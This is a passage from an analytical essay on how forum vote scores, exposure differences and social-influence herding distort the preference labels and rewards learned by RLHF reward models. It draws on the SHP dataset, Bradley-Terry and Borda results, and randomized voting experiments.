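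Hillinger (2005), in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, restates the independence condition for grades as the requirement that a candidate's total not depend on the grades given to other candidates. Net scores satisfy this trivially. The restated condition is much weaker than the original because it takes the grades as given, however people arrive at them. Hillinger writes in one place that voting by grades satisfies independence and in another that it doesn't, presumably with the two versions in mind.

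Arrow gave an example in which removing the option everyone likes least changes the winner, although it should make no difference. Two people value x at 1, y at 0.9 and z at 0, and a third values y at 1, x at 0.5 and z at 0, so y beats x by 2.8 to 2.5. If people always give their best option 1 and their worst 0, then without z the first two give x 1 and y 0, the third does the reverse, and x wins by 2 to 1. Hillinger replies that voters can grade on an independent scale, as a teacher grades an exam, so that removing z doesn't change the other grades. Whether online readers vote this way is an empirical question, and their votes may depend on neighboring items.

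Sorting answers by length, or by their authors' birthdays, also produces a transitive order, and a reward model could in principle learn to reproduce it. A reward model's ability to represent an order by net score is therefore no evidence that the order expresses a preference. If it does express one, we still need to know whose preference it is.

### Items that most voters never saw

In an election, every voter gets the full list of candidates, but forum readers may not see every answer. Suppose a forum has 100 readers and two answers. All 100 see answer X, and 60 upvote it while 40 downvote it, for a score of +20. Only 20 see answer Y, and 18 upvote it while 2 downvote it, so Y scores +16 and loses to X.

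To apply approval-disapproval voting here, we have to fill in the 80 missing ballots on Y with zeros. Alcantud and Laruelle's middle grade already covers voters who are indifferent, abstain or don't know, and they treat someone who doesn't turn up as having marked every candidate 0. Researchers disagree about what this grade means. *Combining the Borda Count with Approval and Disapproval Voting* (García-Lapresta and Martínez-Panero, 2025) lists the terms ten papers use for it, including "abstain", "indifferent", "acceptable", "hesitation" and a question mark. None of these describes a voter who never came across the candidate.

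If the other 80 readers had seen Y and voted, its score could have been anywhere from −64 to +96. Y would have beaten X if at least 43 of them, or 54%, had upvoted it. If chance alone had decided which 20 readers saw Y, we could be fairly confident that Y would have won. If Y were no more popular than X among all 100 readers, a random group of 20 would give it 18 or more upvotes less than one time in 500. But if the 20 scrolled down because they were unusually interested in the subject, the other 80 might have voted differently.

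Approval-disapproval voting is neutral between candidates, meaning that swapping two candidates' names on every ballot swaps their results. The platform as a whole is not neutral between items, because it influences who gets to vote on each one. Suppose Y had been at the top of the page and X further down, with the same approval shares. Y would have scored +80 and X +4, so X would have lost heavily instead of winning narrowly, even though nobody had changed their mind. An election would have the same defect if one candidate's name appeared on only a fifth of the ballot papers, even if officials counted every ballot correctly.

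Dividing by the number of people who saw each item is an obvious remedy, but it can violate consistency. Suppose two forums vote on the same two answers, and everyone who sees an answer votes on it:

| | Answer P | Answer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Forum 1 | 9 up, 1 down | 80 up, 20 down |
| Forum 2 | 30 up, 70 down | 2 up, 8 down |
| Both forums | 39 up, 71 down | 82 up, 28 down |

P has the higher approval share in each forum, 90% to 80% in the first and 30% to 20% in the second. When the forums are pooled, Q leads 75% to 35%, because most of the people who saw Q were in the first forum, where approval was higher. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The net score per view reverses in the same way, since everyone who saw an answer voted.

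The net score is consistent here only because it ranks Q first in each forum separately. Q wins the first forum by +60 to +8 because more people saw it and liked it, and wins the second by −6 to −40 because fewer people saw it and disliked it. Consistency is a sensible requirement when everyone votes on every answer, but when they don't, a rule can satisfy it by ranking the less popular answer first in every forum.

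### What incomplete ballots can establish

Partial ballots don't have to be misleading. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) studies what a platform can prove when each voter sees only a few items. Its main example is Polis, where participants agree or disagree with each other's comments. In a Taiwanese discussion of ride-sharing rules, the average participant voted on 10.57 of the 197 comments, about 5%.

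Estimating each comment's popularity takes fairly few votes if the platform chooses at random who sees it. By the usual formula for sampling error, about 96 random voters are enough to estimate a comment's approval share to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. For 197 comments, that is about 19,000 votes, or 1,800 participants voting at the Taiwanese rate. The platform would have to compare shares, since totals would still depend on how many people it had shown each comment.

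Halpern and colleagues had the more ambitious aim of selecting a few comments that represent the participants. If 51% of people agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, a list of the most popular comments contains nothing from the second set. They therefore want a selection of k comments to satisfy a condition called justified representation. In any group that makes up at least 1/k of the voters and has a comment they all approve, at least one person must approve one of the selected comments.

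Even exact approval rates aren't enough to guarantee that a selection of comments represents the voters. Suppose a platform has to select two comments, half the voters approve only comment 1, and the other half approve only comments 2 and 3. All three have 50% approval, but if the platform leaves out comment 1, half the voters get no comment they approve. To discover this, the platform needs people who voted on at least two of the three. If there are many comments and the platform decides in advance which ones each person will see, it will rarely show anyone the right pair.

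Halpern and colleagues prove that with such a fixed plan, the number of voters required to select two comments grows at least as fast as the square of the total number of comments. For some larger selections it grows at least as fast as the eleventh power, which is impractical. The platform needs far fewer voters if it uses earlier votes to choose what to show next. Their adaptive method keeps a provisional selection, shows it to new voters together with other comments, and swaps in a comment that, judging by the votes, would improve representation. For a selection of fixed size, the number of voters required then grows only slightly faster than the number of comments. Each voter has to judge more comments than the selection contains.

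They tested these methods on 13 Polis datasets, using software to guess the missing votes so they could simulate showing people different comments. An improved version of the adaptive method, with 20 votes per person, met their standard of representation in 83% of cases. Choosing the most approved comments failed to meet it in 38% of cases, even with everyone's votes on every comment.

They also combined votes from two politically opposed subreddits, r/politics and r/Conservative, and selected 10 of 2,135 comments for 608 voters. When they chose the ten most approved comments, about a quarter of the voters approved at most one of them. A method designed for representation, which also had full access to the votes, reduced that share to less than a tenth. So even if everyone saw every comment, ranking by approval could mostly reflect the larger camp's taste.

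The guarantees require the platform to draw voters at random and control what each one sees. On Reddit, readers ordinarily choose which threads to open and how far to scroll. The adaptive method can safely show promising comments to more people because it estimates what proportion of random voters would approve of each comment. Reddit's net score is a total, so it rises when a promising comment gets more exposure.

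### Three grades and strength of feeling

Hillinger argues for grades on the utilitarian ground that the best candidate is the one who gives people the greatest total utility. If grades measure utility, adding them up finds that candidate. Suppose someone has to choose a voting rule before knowing which voter they will be, with an equal chance of being any of them. Their expected utility from a candidate is the average of everyone's grades, so they would want the candidate with the highest total to win. For this argument to work on a website, the average has to include people who never saw the item. In the forum of 100 readers, someone choosing a rule would have an 80% chance of being a reader whose opinion of Y is unknown, and counting that opinion as 0 would be a guess.

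Hillinger prefers the grades −1, 0 and 1 to plain approval because people can feel neutral and because voters get some satisfaction from voting against a candidate they dislike. As evidence that people want a middle grade, he points to committee members who abstain even though they are present and know their vote could matter. He also cites elections in the Republic of Venice in which voters could cast a ball for favor, opposition or doubt. In some of these elections, a vote of doubt meant that the matter needed more discussion, and in others the officials didn't count it.

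Three grades measure utility very coarsely, though, since every upvote counts as +1 however strongly the voter feels. Hillinger regards the choice of scale as a practical question for experiments, but the claim that the winner has the greatest total utility depends on that choice.

Felsenthal (1989), in *On combining approval with disapproval voting*, argues that the middle grade, abstention, shouldn't matter. A voter whose ballot could decide the result never gains by abstaining on a candidate, since a full vote for or against has more effect. If every voter therefore votes for or against every candidate, each candidate's net score is twice its approvals minus the number of voters. Since the number of voters is the same for every candidate, net scores rank the candidates in the same order as approval voting.

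Alcantud and Laruelle call this conclusion controversial, because voters in French experiments did abstain when they could. They suggest that people would rather abstain than express a random or false opinion. Felsenthal's argument is even weaker online, where most readers don't vote on most items and few are trying to decide a contest. But it does show that a zero can't mean mild feeling for everyone, because a strategic voter with mild feelings votes +1 or −1, while a sincere one may not vote.

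Voters also respond to how the grades are labelled. Adding 1 to every grade turns −1, 0 and 1 into 0, 1 and 2 without changing who wins, provided every voter grades every candidate. During the first round of the 2012 French presidential election, Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues tested whether voters treat the two scales as equivalent (*How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, 2017). They invited 4,319 voters at five polling stations to try other voting rules after casting their official ballots, and 2,340 accepted. Some stations used 0, 1 and 2, and others used −1, 0 and 1.

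Voters distributed the lowest, middle and highest grades differently on the two scales, and the size of the difference depended on the candidate. However, the scales were tried in different towns, and the researchers could correct for this only by weighting the results. They also counted a blank as 0, which was the lowest grade on one scale and the middle grade on the other. Little-known candidates, whom many voters left blank, therefore did better on the scale with a negative grade, even if voters' opinions of them were the same.

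*Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2020) dealt with both problems in a follow-up at the 2017 election. It randomly assigned different scales to voters at the same polling stations in Strasbourg and counted a blank as the lowest grade on every scale. Negative grades still helped minor candidates and hurt major ones. Voters evidently hesitated to give −1 to a candidate they would have given 0 on a scale starting at 0. Many voters also used the middle grades, contrary to the strategic prediction, and so had less influence on the result than those who used only the extremes.

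Voters in 2017 knew that a blank would count as the lowest grade, because the rule was printed on the ballot paper and volunteers reminded them of it. Many therefore never ticked that grade. Baujard and colleagues note that counting those blanks as the middle grade instead would have dramatically raised the score of Marine Le Pen, who aroused strong opinions and little indifference. A reader who scrolls past a comment isn't told how that blank will count, and the net score treats it as 0 whatever the reason for it.

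## What a reward model represents when its labels come from votes

To train a reward model on votes, a developer first has to turn vote totals into preference pairs. The rules for forming these pairs determine how much the labels reflect differences in exposure. Training then combines the labels into a single ranking of responses, and in simple cases we can prove which voting rule that ranking follows.

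### How Stanford built its pairs

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 subreddits, most of which are for questions about subjects such as cooking, law or physics. Both comments in a pair reply directly to the same post. Stanford kept a pair only if the comment written later had the higher score, and labeled that comment as preferred. Earlier comments tend to get more exposure, so when the earlier comment has the higher score, exposure alone might explain it.

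The dataset's documentation gives two conflicting versions of this rule. In a numbered list of criteria, the preferred comment is the one written "no later than" the other. The introduction gives the opposite order and explains the reasoning behind it. The introduction's version is correct, because one data field is defined as the number of seconds by which the preferred comment came after the other, and it is never negative.

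The rule relies on the fact that if the later comment has a higher score and had no more exposure than the earlier one, its net score per view must also be higher. This holds only when the scores are positive. A late comment at −1 after 10 views has a higher score than an early one at −5 after 1,000 views, but a lower net score per view. Stanford avoided this problem by requiring each comment to have a displayed score of at least 2, which means at least one more upvote than downvotes from other people.

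Several other filters limit what a model can learn from the data. Each post had to be an unedited text post from before 2023, with a score of at least 10 and no adult content label. Stanford left out comments by moderators, deleted users and the post's author. Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than 1,000 posts from a subreddit, so Stanford started with each subreddit's 1,000 highest-scoring posts of all time and searched for the 25 posts most similar to each of those posts. It took at most 50 comments from any post.

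The dataset therefore excludes comments with more downvotes than upvotes, comments with no votes, and all comments from threads that few people noticed. A reward model trained on it learns to tell well-liked answers from better-liked ones, but its training data includes no answers that voters rejected. Four of the subreddits (for engineering, cooking, baking and changing people's minds) supply more than half of the pairs, while the social science subreddit supplies less than 1%.

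The time rule also means that the preferred comment in every pair is the later one, unless both were written in the same second. A reward model is given the comments' text but not their timestamps, and late comments may read differently from early ones. They may be longer because they took longer to write, or they may correct earlier answers. A model could learn to reward these signs of lateness, and the data contain no counterexamples in which the earlier comment won.

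### What the time rule misses

The arithmetic depends on the later comment having had no more exposure, but Stanford could check only that it was posted later. Suppose someone answers a question late at night, and 50 people read the answer and give it a net score of +10. In the morning someone else answers, a few quick upvotes move the new answer to the top of the page, and the post becomes popular. After that, 2,000 new visitors read the top answer, and almost nobody scrolls down to the earlier one. The second answer ends up at +24.

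SHP's rule would label the second answer as preferred, even though readers of the first answer were about 17 times as favorable, with a net score per view of 0.2 compared with 0.012. The rule removes the advantage of having been on the page longer, but not that of having been near the top when most readers came.

Stanford suggests training only on pairs where one score is at least twice the other, because those pairs provide a stronger signal. This pair would pass that test too. The documentation also says the labels might have been different if users had voted without seeing the current scores, since a high score attracts more upvotes.

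### Other ways to turn votes into pairs

In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft (2020) used a different time rule for Reddit replies. They paired two replies to the same comment or post only if they were written within an hour of each other and the winner's score was higher by some minimum amount. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes could only be the loser in a pair. Unlike SHP's rule, this one allows the earlier reply to win, so the winner may have had up to an hour longer to collect votes, which could matter a great deal in a busy thread.

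Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, describe no time rule. For Reddit they labeled the comment with more upvotes as better. For Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, they first put the votes on a logarithmic scale:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer

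Answers with negative totals got a score of −1. Two answers formed a pair only if their scores differed. Taking logarithms preserves the order of the answers, but rounding makes many of them tie. All answers with 11 to 21 upvotes get a 4, so an answer with 20 doesn't beat one with 12. The thresholds are arbitrary, since an answer with 11 upvotes does beat one with 10. The scale also doesn't correct for exposure, so an answer with eight times as many viewers who voted in the same way would score about 3 higher.

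Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, used a simpler method to make about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. They picked two answers to a question at random and labeled the one with the higher net score as preferred, again with no time rule. They counted the asker's acceptance as one extra upvote, whereas on the logarithmic scale it is worth roughly a doubling of the votes, and this difference can reverse a label. If an accepted answer has 5 upvotes and another answer has 10, the accepted answer wins by 4 to 3 on the logarithmic scale but loses by 6 to 10 under the simpler method.

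Wang and colleagues also trained separate models on pairs whose scores differed by 1–2, 3–5, 6–10, and 11 or more, and found that all four did about equally well on standard tests. We might expect pairs with wider gaps to train better models if those gaps meant clearer preferences. They may not because wide gaps often come from differences in exposure. Stanford's advice to prefer wide gaps doesn't directly conflict with this result, because it concerns the ratio of the scores, which is the same for 2 against 1 as for 200 against 100 even though the gaps are very different.

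Most developers use votes to choose the winning answer, then discard the size of the gap. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) kept it in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*. They trained their model to separate the two answers' rewards by at least the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of their votes. An answer with ten times as many votes as the other should have a reward at least 1 higher, and one with a hundred times as many, at least 2 higher. But if one answer has 200 votes and another has 20 only because ten times as many people saw the first, the model learns to separate two answers that readers liked equally. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that position affects votes and that popular answers attract more votes.

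All these methods compare only responses to the same question or post. This removes the effects of whatever the responses share, such as the size of the forum and the popularity of the question, but not the effects of differences in placement or timing. *EnDex* (2022), which measured how engaging a comment is, tried to correct for exposure directly. It estimated a thread's popularity from the upvotes and replies on the parent post, then adjusted the scores of the replies. But two replies to the same post get the same popularity estimate, so the adjustment wouldn't change which has the higher score.

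Developers also choose how much each community counts. *PrefPalette* (2025) uses 10,000 pairs from each of several hundred subreddits, about 6.8 million in total, so that a small forum contributes as much as a huge one. In SHP, a forum counts for more if it has more pairs that pass the filters.

### The Bradley-Terry loss and the Borda score

To train a reward model, developers minimize a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's rewards fit the labels. For one preference pair, the Bradley-Terry loss is:

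loss = −log σ(reward of the preferred response − reward of the other), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

The loss for a pair is 0.69 if the two responses have equal rewards. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred response's reward is 2 higher and rises to 2.13 if that reward is 2 lower. The total loss is the sum over all pairs.

When people disagree, no set of rewards can fit every label. Suppose 100 readers rank three answers. Sixty of them rank a first, then b, then c, and the other forty rank b first, then c, then a. If these readers compare the answers two at a time, 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer a to c, and everyone prefers b to c.

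*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) explains that, for a single pair, the best gap in reward is the logarithm of the odds of the label. If 60% of readers prefer a to b and 60% prefer a to c, the odds for each pair are 1.5 to 1, so the best gap is 0.41. Those gaps would give b and c equal rewards, although every reader prefers b to c, so the rewards have to be a compromise among the three pairs.

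The compromise ranks responses by their Borda scores if there is unlimited data, people compare every pair of responses equally often, and each response can have any reward, regardless of the others' rewards. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

Let P(y, z) be the fraction of people who prefer response y to response z. If we raise the reward of y slightly, the loss changes at a rate proportional to the sum, over every other response z, of:

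σ(reward of y − reward of z) − P(y, z)

The first term is the model's predicted fraction of people who prefer y to z, and the second is the true fraction. At the minimum loss, the sum must be zero for every response, because otherwise a small change in that response's reward would reduce the loss. So the model may be wrong about individual pairs, but for each response its average predicted win rate equals the true average, which is the Borda score.

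It remains to show that a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Define f(t) as the sum of σ(t − reward of z) over all the responses, including y itself. Comparing y with itself adds ½, so with n responses:

f(reward of y) = ½ + (n − 1) × Borda score of y

The function f is the same for every response and always increases with t, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

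In the example, a's Borda score is 60%, because it wins 60% of its comparisons with both b and c. For b it is 70%, the average of 40% and 100%, and for c it is 20%. So b comes first, although 60 of the 100 readers prefer a to b. Setting a's reward at 0 and minimizing the loss gives b a reward of about 0.31 and c about −1.24. The model then predicts that 58% of readers prefer b to a, but only 40% do. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example with the same proportions, in which five people choose a favorite color. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, who wrote the paper, consider the result counterintuitive.

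Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favoring broadly acceptable responses over those that a narrower majority supports. Critics say this rewards blandness. The result also depends on which other responses are in the comparison. Without c, a beats b by 60% to 40%, so b leads only because the comparison includes c, which nobody prefers to b. Adding a second answer almost identical to c would raise b's Borda score to 80% and leave a's at 60%. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models, which often produce many versions of the same answer.

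According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation for the average win rates appears in Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied the result to reinforcement learning from human feedback and pointed out that it gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 readers who like a best pretended to like b least, b's Borda score would drop to 40%, c's would rise to 50%, and a would win with 60%.

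Real reward models don't satisfy the assumptions exactly, since they compute rewards from the text and can't adjust each one separately. This can make their rankings worse than the Borda order. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied models whose reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, they found a case with six responses in which the trained model ranks one response above another that every voter prefers. Large neural networks are far more flexible than weighted sums, so the Borda order more closely approximates what they learn.

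### Majority labels and the Copeland rule

Some developers ask several annotators to compare each pair and record only the majority's choice. In the example, they would record that a beats b, a beats c and b beats c, without the percentages.

The proof still works, but with different fractions. P(y, z) is now 1 if a majority prefers y to z and 0 if a majority prefers z, so its average over the other responses is the share of them that y beats. Ranking candidates by how many others they beat in majority contests is called the Copeland rule. It ranks a first with two wins, b second with one, and c last with none. The winner changes from b to a only because the developer recorded the same reader opinions differently.

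An and colleagues note that if a pair of responses always gets the same label, no finite gap in reward minimizes the loss, because widening the gap always reduces it a little more. Developers can stop the rewards from growing without limit by adding a small penalty for large ones. The penalty adds a term to the left side of the equation that also increases with the reward of y, so the order of the responses still follows the Copeland rule.

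### What labels from net scores produce

When labels come from net scores, the recorded fraction for any two responses is 100% or 0%, as with majority labels. But the label favors the response with the higher net score, regardless of how many people prefer one response to the other. By the same proof, if the data include every pair of responses with different scores, the rewards follow the order of the net scores.

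Anything that influenced the order of the scores, including exposure, also influences the order of the rewards. The labels don't include the margins between scores, so scores of 41, 40 and 3 produce the same three labels, and therefore the same rewards, as scores of 4,000, 40 and 3. The gap in reward between two responses would normally indicate how many people prefer one to the other, but here it depends on the ranks of the responses and the strength of the penalty.

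SHP's time rule only partly determines the order of comments. Suppose three comments, written one after another, have scores of 10, 5 and 8. The third beats the second because it is later and has a higher score. The first has the highest score, but it doesn't form a pair with either of the others because they came later and scored lower. The labels would fit equally well whether the first comment's reward was the highest or the lowest.

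Rewards for different prompts aren't comparable either, because the labels only compare responses to the same prompt and training uses only the differences in their rewards. The best of five terrible answers could get the same reward as the best of five excellent ones. Dai and Fleisig (2024) observe in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that developers nevertheless want a reward model that can score any response to any prompt. In practice, the overall level of reward for a prompt depends on how the model generalizes from other prompts, and the labels provide no direct test of that level.

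Whether this matters depends on how developers use the rewards. Wang and colleagues trained their language model with a method that takes several responses to the same prompt and subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, which cancels the level. But the level would matter to a developer who discards every response with a reward below a fixed threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns against interpreting a raw reward as an absolute measure of utility.

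### The same opinions with different votes

The order of net scores can differ from readers' preferences even when all the answers get equal exposure. If the same 100 readers see all three answers and vote on them, their rankings still don't determine their votes, because each reader also has to decide how good an answer must be to deserve an upvote and how bad to deserve a downvote.

| How the readers vote | Net score of a | Net score of b | Net score of c | Order |
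|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone upvotes only their favorite | 60 | 40 | 0 | a, b, c |
| The 60 upvote a and b; the 40 upvote b and downvote a | 20 | 100 | 0 | b, a, c |
| The 60 don't vote; the 40 upvote b and downvote a | −40 | 40 | 0 | b, c, a |

In every row, the readers have the same rankings and vote consistently with them. The Borda order is therefore always b, a, c, and the Copeland order is always a, b, c. But the net scores change the order. In the first row, a scores 60 and b scores 40, while in the second, a scores 20 and b scores 100. In the third, a scores lower than even c, although 60 of the 100 readers prefer a to c.

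Labeling pairs from the first row would teach the reward model that a is better than b, and labeling them from the second row would teach it the opposite. The totals in either row don't show that 60% of the readers prefer a. Only the comparison on which all the readers agree is safe in every case. Everyone ranks b above c, so nobody gives c a better vote than b, and c can at most tie with b.

The first row happens to match the Copeland order and the second the Borda order, but a forum's readers need not follow either pattern. How they vote probably depends on the site's customs, such as whether people upvote everything useful or only the best answer, and whether they consider a downvote rude. Approval-disapproval voting takes as given how people turned their opinions into ballots.

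### How a consistent bias gets into the reward

A reward model usually can't memorize the rank of every comment. It has to predict the labels from the text, and it learns from many threads at once. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Their main examples are the annotator's identity and the criteria they used. With votes, hidden context would also include each comment's exposure, its position and the score readers saw.

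Some hidden context does little harm. Consider two kinds of comment, jokes and explanations, that compete in many threads, and let the reward model give one reward to each kind. A joke gets the higher net score if its exposure times its net score per view is greater than the same product for the explanation. Assume that both kinds have positive net scores per view, and that exposure varies at random from comment to comment, with many comments seen by few people and a few seen by many (technically, an exponential distribution). If average exposure is the same for both kinds, the probability that the joke wins is:

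J / (J + E)

where J and E are the net scores per view of jokes and explanations. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with each kind's reward equal to the logarithm of its net score per view. Random differences in exposure make individual labels unreliable, but over enough threads the model recovers the right order. It even recovers how much better readers like one kind than the other, which no single label records.

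Now let jokes get k times as much exposure on average, perhaps because people post them early. The probability that the joke wins becomes kJ / (kJ + E), and the gap in reward becomes:

log(J/E) + log k

The reward includes the advantage in exposure. If readers like jokes and explanations equally and jokes get twice the exposure, jokes win two-thirds of the pairs and their reward is 0.69 higher. If jokes get four times the exposure, they win two-thirds of the pairs even when readers like explanations twice as much.

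More data doesn't correct this. The typical random error in the estimated gap of 0.69 is about 0.07 with 1,000 independent pairs and about 0.002 with a million, so the estimate gets closer to 0.69 even though the correct value is 0. You can't detect the mistake from the labels, because jokes that are twice as popular and jokes that get twice the exposure would produce the same proportion of wins.

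Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, derive how label bias from any source changes the learned reward. They focus on paid annotators and present as a hypothesis to test that stress might change their judgment, but the same algebra applies to votes. If a bias changes the share of labels favoring a response, the gap in reward changes by the difference in log-odds. An increase from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the gap, while an increase from 90% to 93% adds 0.39. A bias of a few percentage points therefore has a larger effect on responses that already win most of the time.

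They also distinguish bias from correlation between labels. Correlated labels contain less information than the same number of independent labels. In one of their examples, 1,000 annotators who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Pairs from votes are correlated too, since all the pairs from a thread of 50 comments depend on just 50 scores. If lucky placement raised one comment's score, that affects all 49 of its pairs.

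Training the language model can then magnify a small bias. Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that, in the ideal case, a change in the reward gap between two responses multiplies the odds of producing one over the other by e^(change in gap / strength of penalty). With an illustrative penalty strength of 0.1, the bias of 0.12 multiplies the favored response's odds by about 3.3, and doubling the exposure of jokes would multiply their odds by 1,024.

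A developer who knew k could subtract log k from the gap. Estimating k would require view counts for each comment, which Reddit doesn't publish, or an experiment that randomizes what readers see.

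## Randomised experiments on votes and displayed scores

A comment with a high score may keep gaining upvotes because readers follow earlier voters, or because the comment is good. Ordinary voting records rarely show which, because good comments also tend to do well early on. Randomised experiments can separate the two explanations. Researchers change how readers see a random selection of items and leave a control group alone. With thousands of items, the groups should be about equally good on average, so a clear difference in their later votes must come from the change.

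### A planted first vote

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, reported an experiment on an unnamed news discussion site similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly assigned 101,281 comments to three groups. They gave each comment in one group an artificial upvote as soon as it appeared, gave each comment in another an artificial downvote, and left the third group alone.

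The next person to view a comment with a planted upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it than a comment the researchers had left alone. That is a relative increase, so a 5% chance of an upvote would become 6.6%. Comments with a planted upvote also had final scores 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to end up with a very high score.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* points out that the site listed comments by recency, so a planted vote couldn't move a comment up the page. The increase therefore looks like herding, with little or no position bias.

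Comments with a planted downvote attracted more downvotes, but the increase in upvotes was larger. The review *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports that the net effect was slightly positive and not statistically significant. Aral told MIT News that people are more skeptical of negative influence and tend to "correct" a negative vote.

Both kinds of planted vote made people more likely to vote at all, so part of the effect could have come from attracting different voters, such as people who upvote nearly everything. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that the team found little evidence of this. But the proportion of upvotes changed within the same groups of users, and the team concluded that some people's opinions had changed.

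Some invented figures show how changes in the vote rate and the approval share could combine to produce these results. Let 1,000 people see each comment:

| Planted vote | Vote rate | Approval share | Votes | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 80% | 50 | +30 |
| Upvote | 5.5% | 84% | 55 | +37 |
| Downvote | 6% | 76% | 60 | +31 |

In the second row, two modest changes raise the score by about 25%. In the third, the approval share falls, but enough extra people vote, most of them positively, to keep the score almost unchanged. A downvote can therefore influence readers even when the net score stays stable.

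Upvotes led to herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or the "fun" category. Sociologist Duncan Watts, who wasn't involved, asked whether the positive bias was specific to this site. If users upvote most of what they vote on, anything that draws attention to a comment will tend to raise its score.

An increase of 25% can reverse many preference pairs. For example, a comment that would have scored 40 would instead score 50 and overtake a rival at 45. Stanford's suggested filter, which keeps only pairs whose scores differ at least twofold, would exclude this pair. But 25% is an average, and the filter wouldn't exclude cases where an early vote more than doubled a score.

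### The same test on Reddit

*Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (Glenski, Johnston and Weninger, 2015) reports a similar experiment on Reddit posts, run between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes, a program selected the newest post on the site and, with equal probability, upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. It cast some of the votes immediately and others after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded each post's score, and the researchers removed the effect of their own vote.

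Glenski and Weninger ran a separate experiment on comments over the same months, which they reported in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*. Their program selected the newest comment on whichever post was at the top of Reddit's "rising" list. Here are the average effects on final scores:

| Items | How the site ordered them | Planted upvote | Planted downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101,281 comments (Muchnik and colleagues) | By recency | +25% | No significant change |
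| 93,019 Reddit posts | By votes and other factors | +11.02% | −5.15% |
| 96,486 Reddit comments | By votes, within each thread | No significant change | −37.4% |

The averages for posts mostly reflect a small number of very successful ones. The median final score was 2 for both control and upvoted posts, and 1 for downvoted posts. Upvoted posts were 24.6% more likely than control posts to reach a score of 2,000. Downvotes did not change a post's chance of a very high score, perhaps because one early downvote usually has little effect on a post that thousands of people will like.

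The disagreement about downvotes may come from how the sites order their items. In 2015, Glenski and colleagues wrote that the reason was unclear. The later paper attributes most of the increase for upvoted posts to position bias, since an upvote moves a post up the page and most votes on Reddit are upvotes. Reddit also displays only the top 200 comments by default, so in a large thread one downvote may be enough to hide a new comment.

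This would also explain why readers corrected downvotes on the other site but not on Reddit. People can correct an unfair downvote only if they see the comment, and they still see it on a site that orders comments by recency. However, Glenski and Weninger didn't record where the comments were on the page, so they couldn't test this explanation. The sites also differed in other ways. Watts thought users' friends made the corrections, and Reddit has few such friendships. In more than 99.9% of the replies the researchers examined, the user had never replied to that person before.

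The comment results need more caution than the post results. The paper gives the total as 128,316 comments in one place and 96,486 in another. The difference is exactly the size of the downvoted group, so the larger figure probably counts that group twice. A more serious problem is that the upvoted group had 35,704 comments and the control group only 28,952, a gap that would almost never occur by chance if comments were equally likely to be assigned to either group. If comments dropped out of the data for reasons connected with their scores, the groups were no longer comparable, and some of the 37.4% could be an artifact.

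The finding that upvotes had no effect on comments is also uncertain. Average scores didn't differ significantly, but tests that compare ranks did show a difference. The effect faded as the program waited longer to vote, and with an hour's delay it was no longer significant by the researchers' standard. The delay made little difference for posts.

Despite these doubts, the Reddit experiments match what happens in training data more closely than the first experiment does, because a vote on Reddit changes both the displayed score and the ranking. The experiments can't show how much each change contributes to the effect. Some Reddit users exploit the effect by asking a few friends to upvote a new post, which Glenski and Weninger call "vote nudging".

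### Eight histories of the same songs

Researchers can measure the effect of one extra vote by planting it. To measure how much a whole ranking depends on chance, they have to run the same site several times from the beginning. Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Their website, MusicLab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants chose songs from a menu, rated each one they heard from one to five stars, and could then download it.

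The website randomly assigned each participant to one of nine "worlds", all of which started with zero downloads. In eight of them, with about 700 participants each, the menu showed how many times earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. The ninth, with about 1,400, showed no counts and listed the songs in a random order for each person.

The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 7,149 and then 7,192 participants. In experiment 1, every world had a grid of songs in random order, so only the counts differed. In experiment 2, the songs were in a single column, ranked by downloads in the eight worlds with counts.

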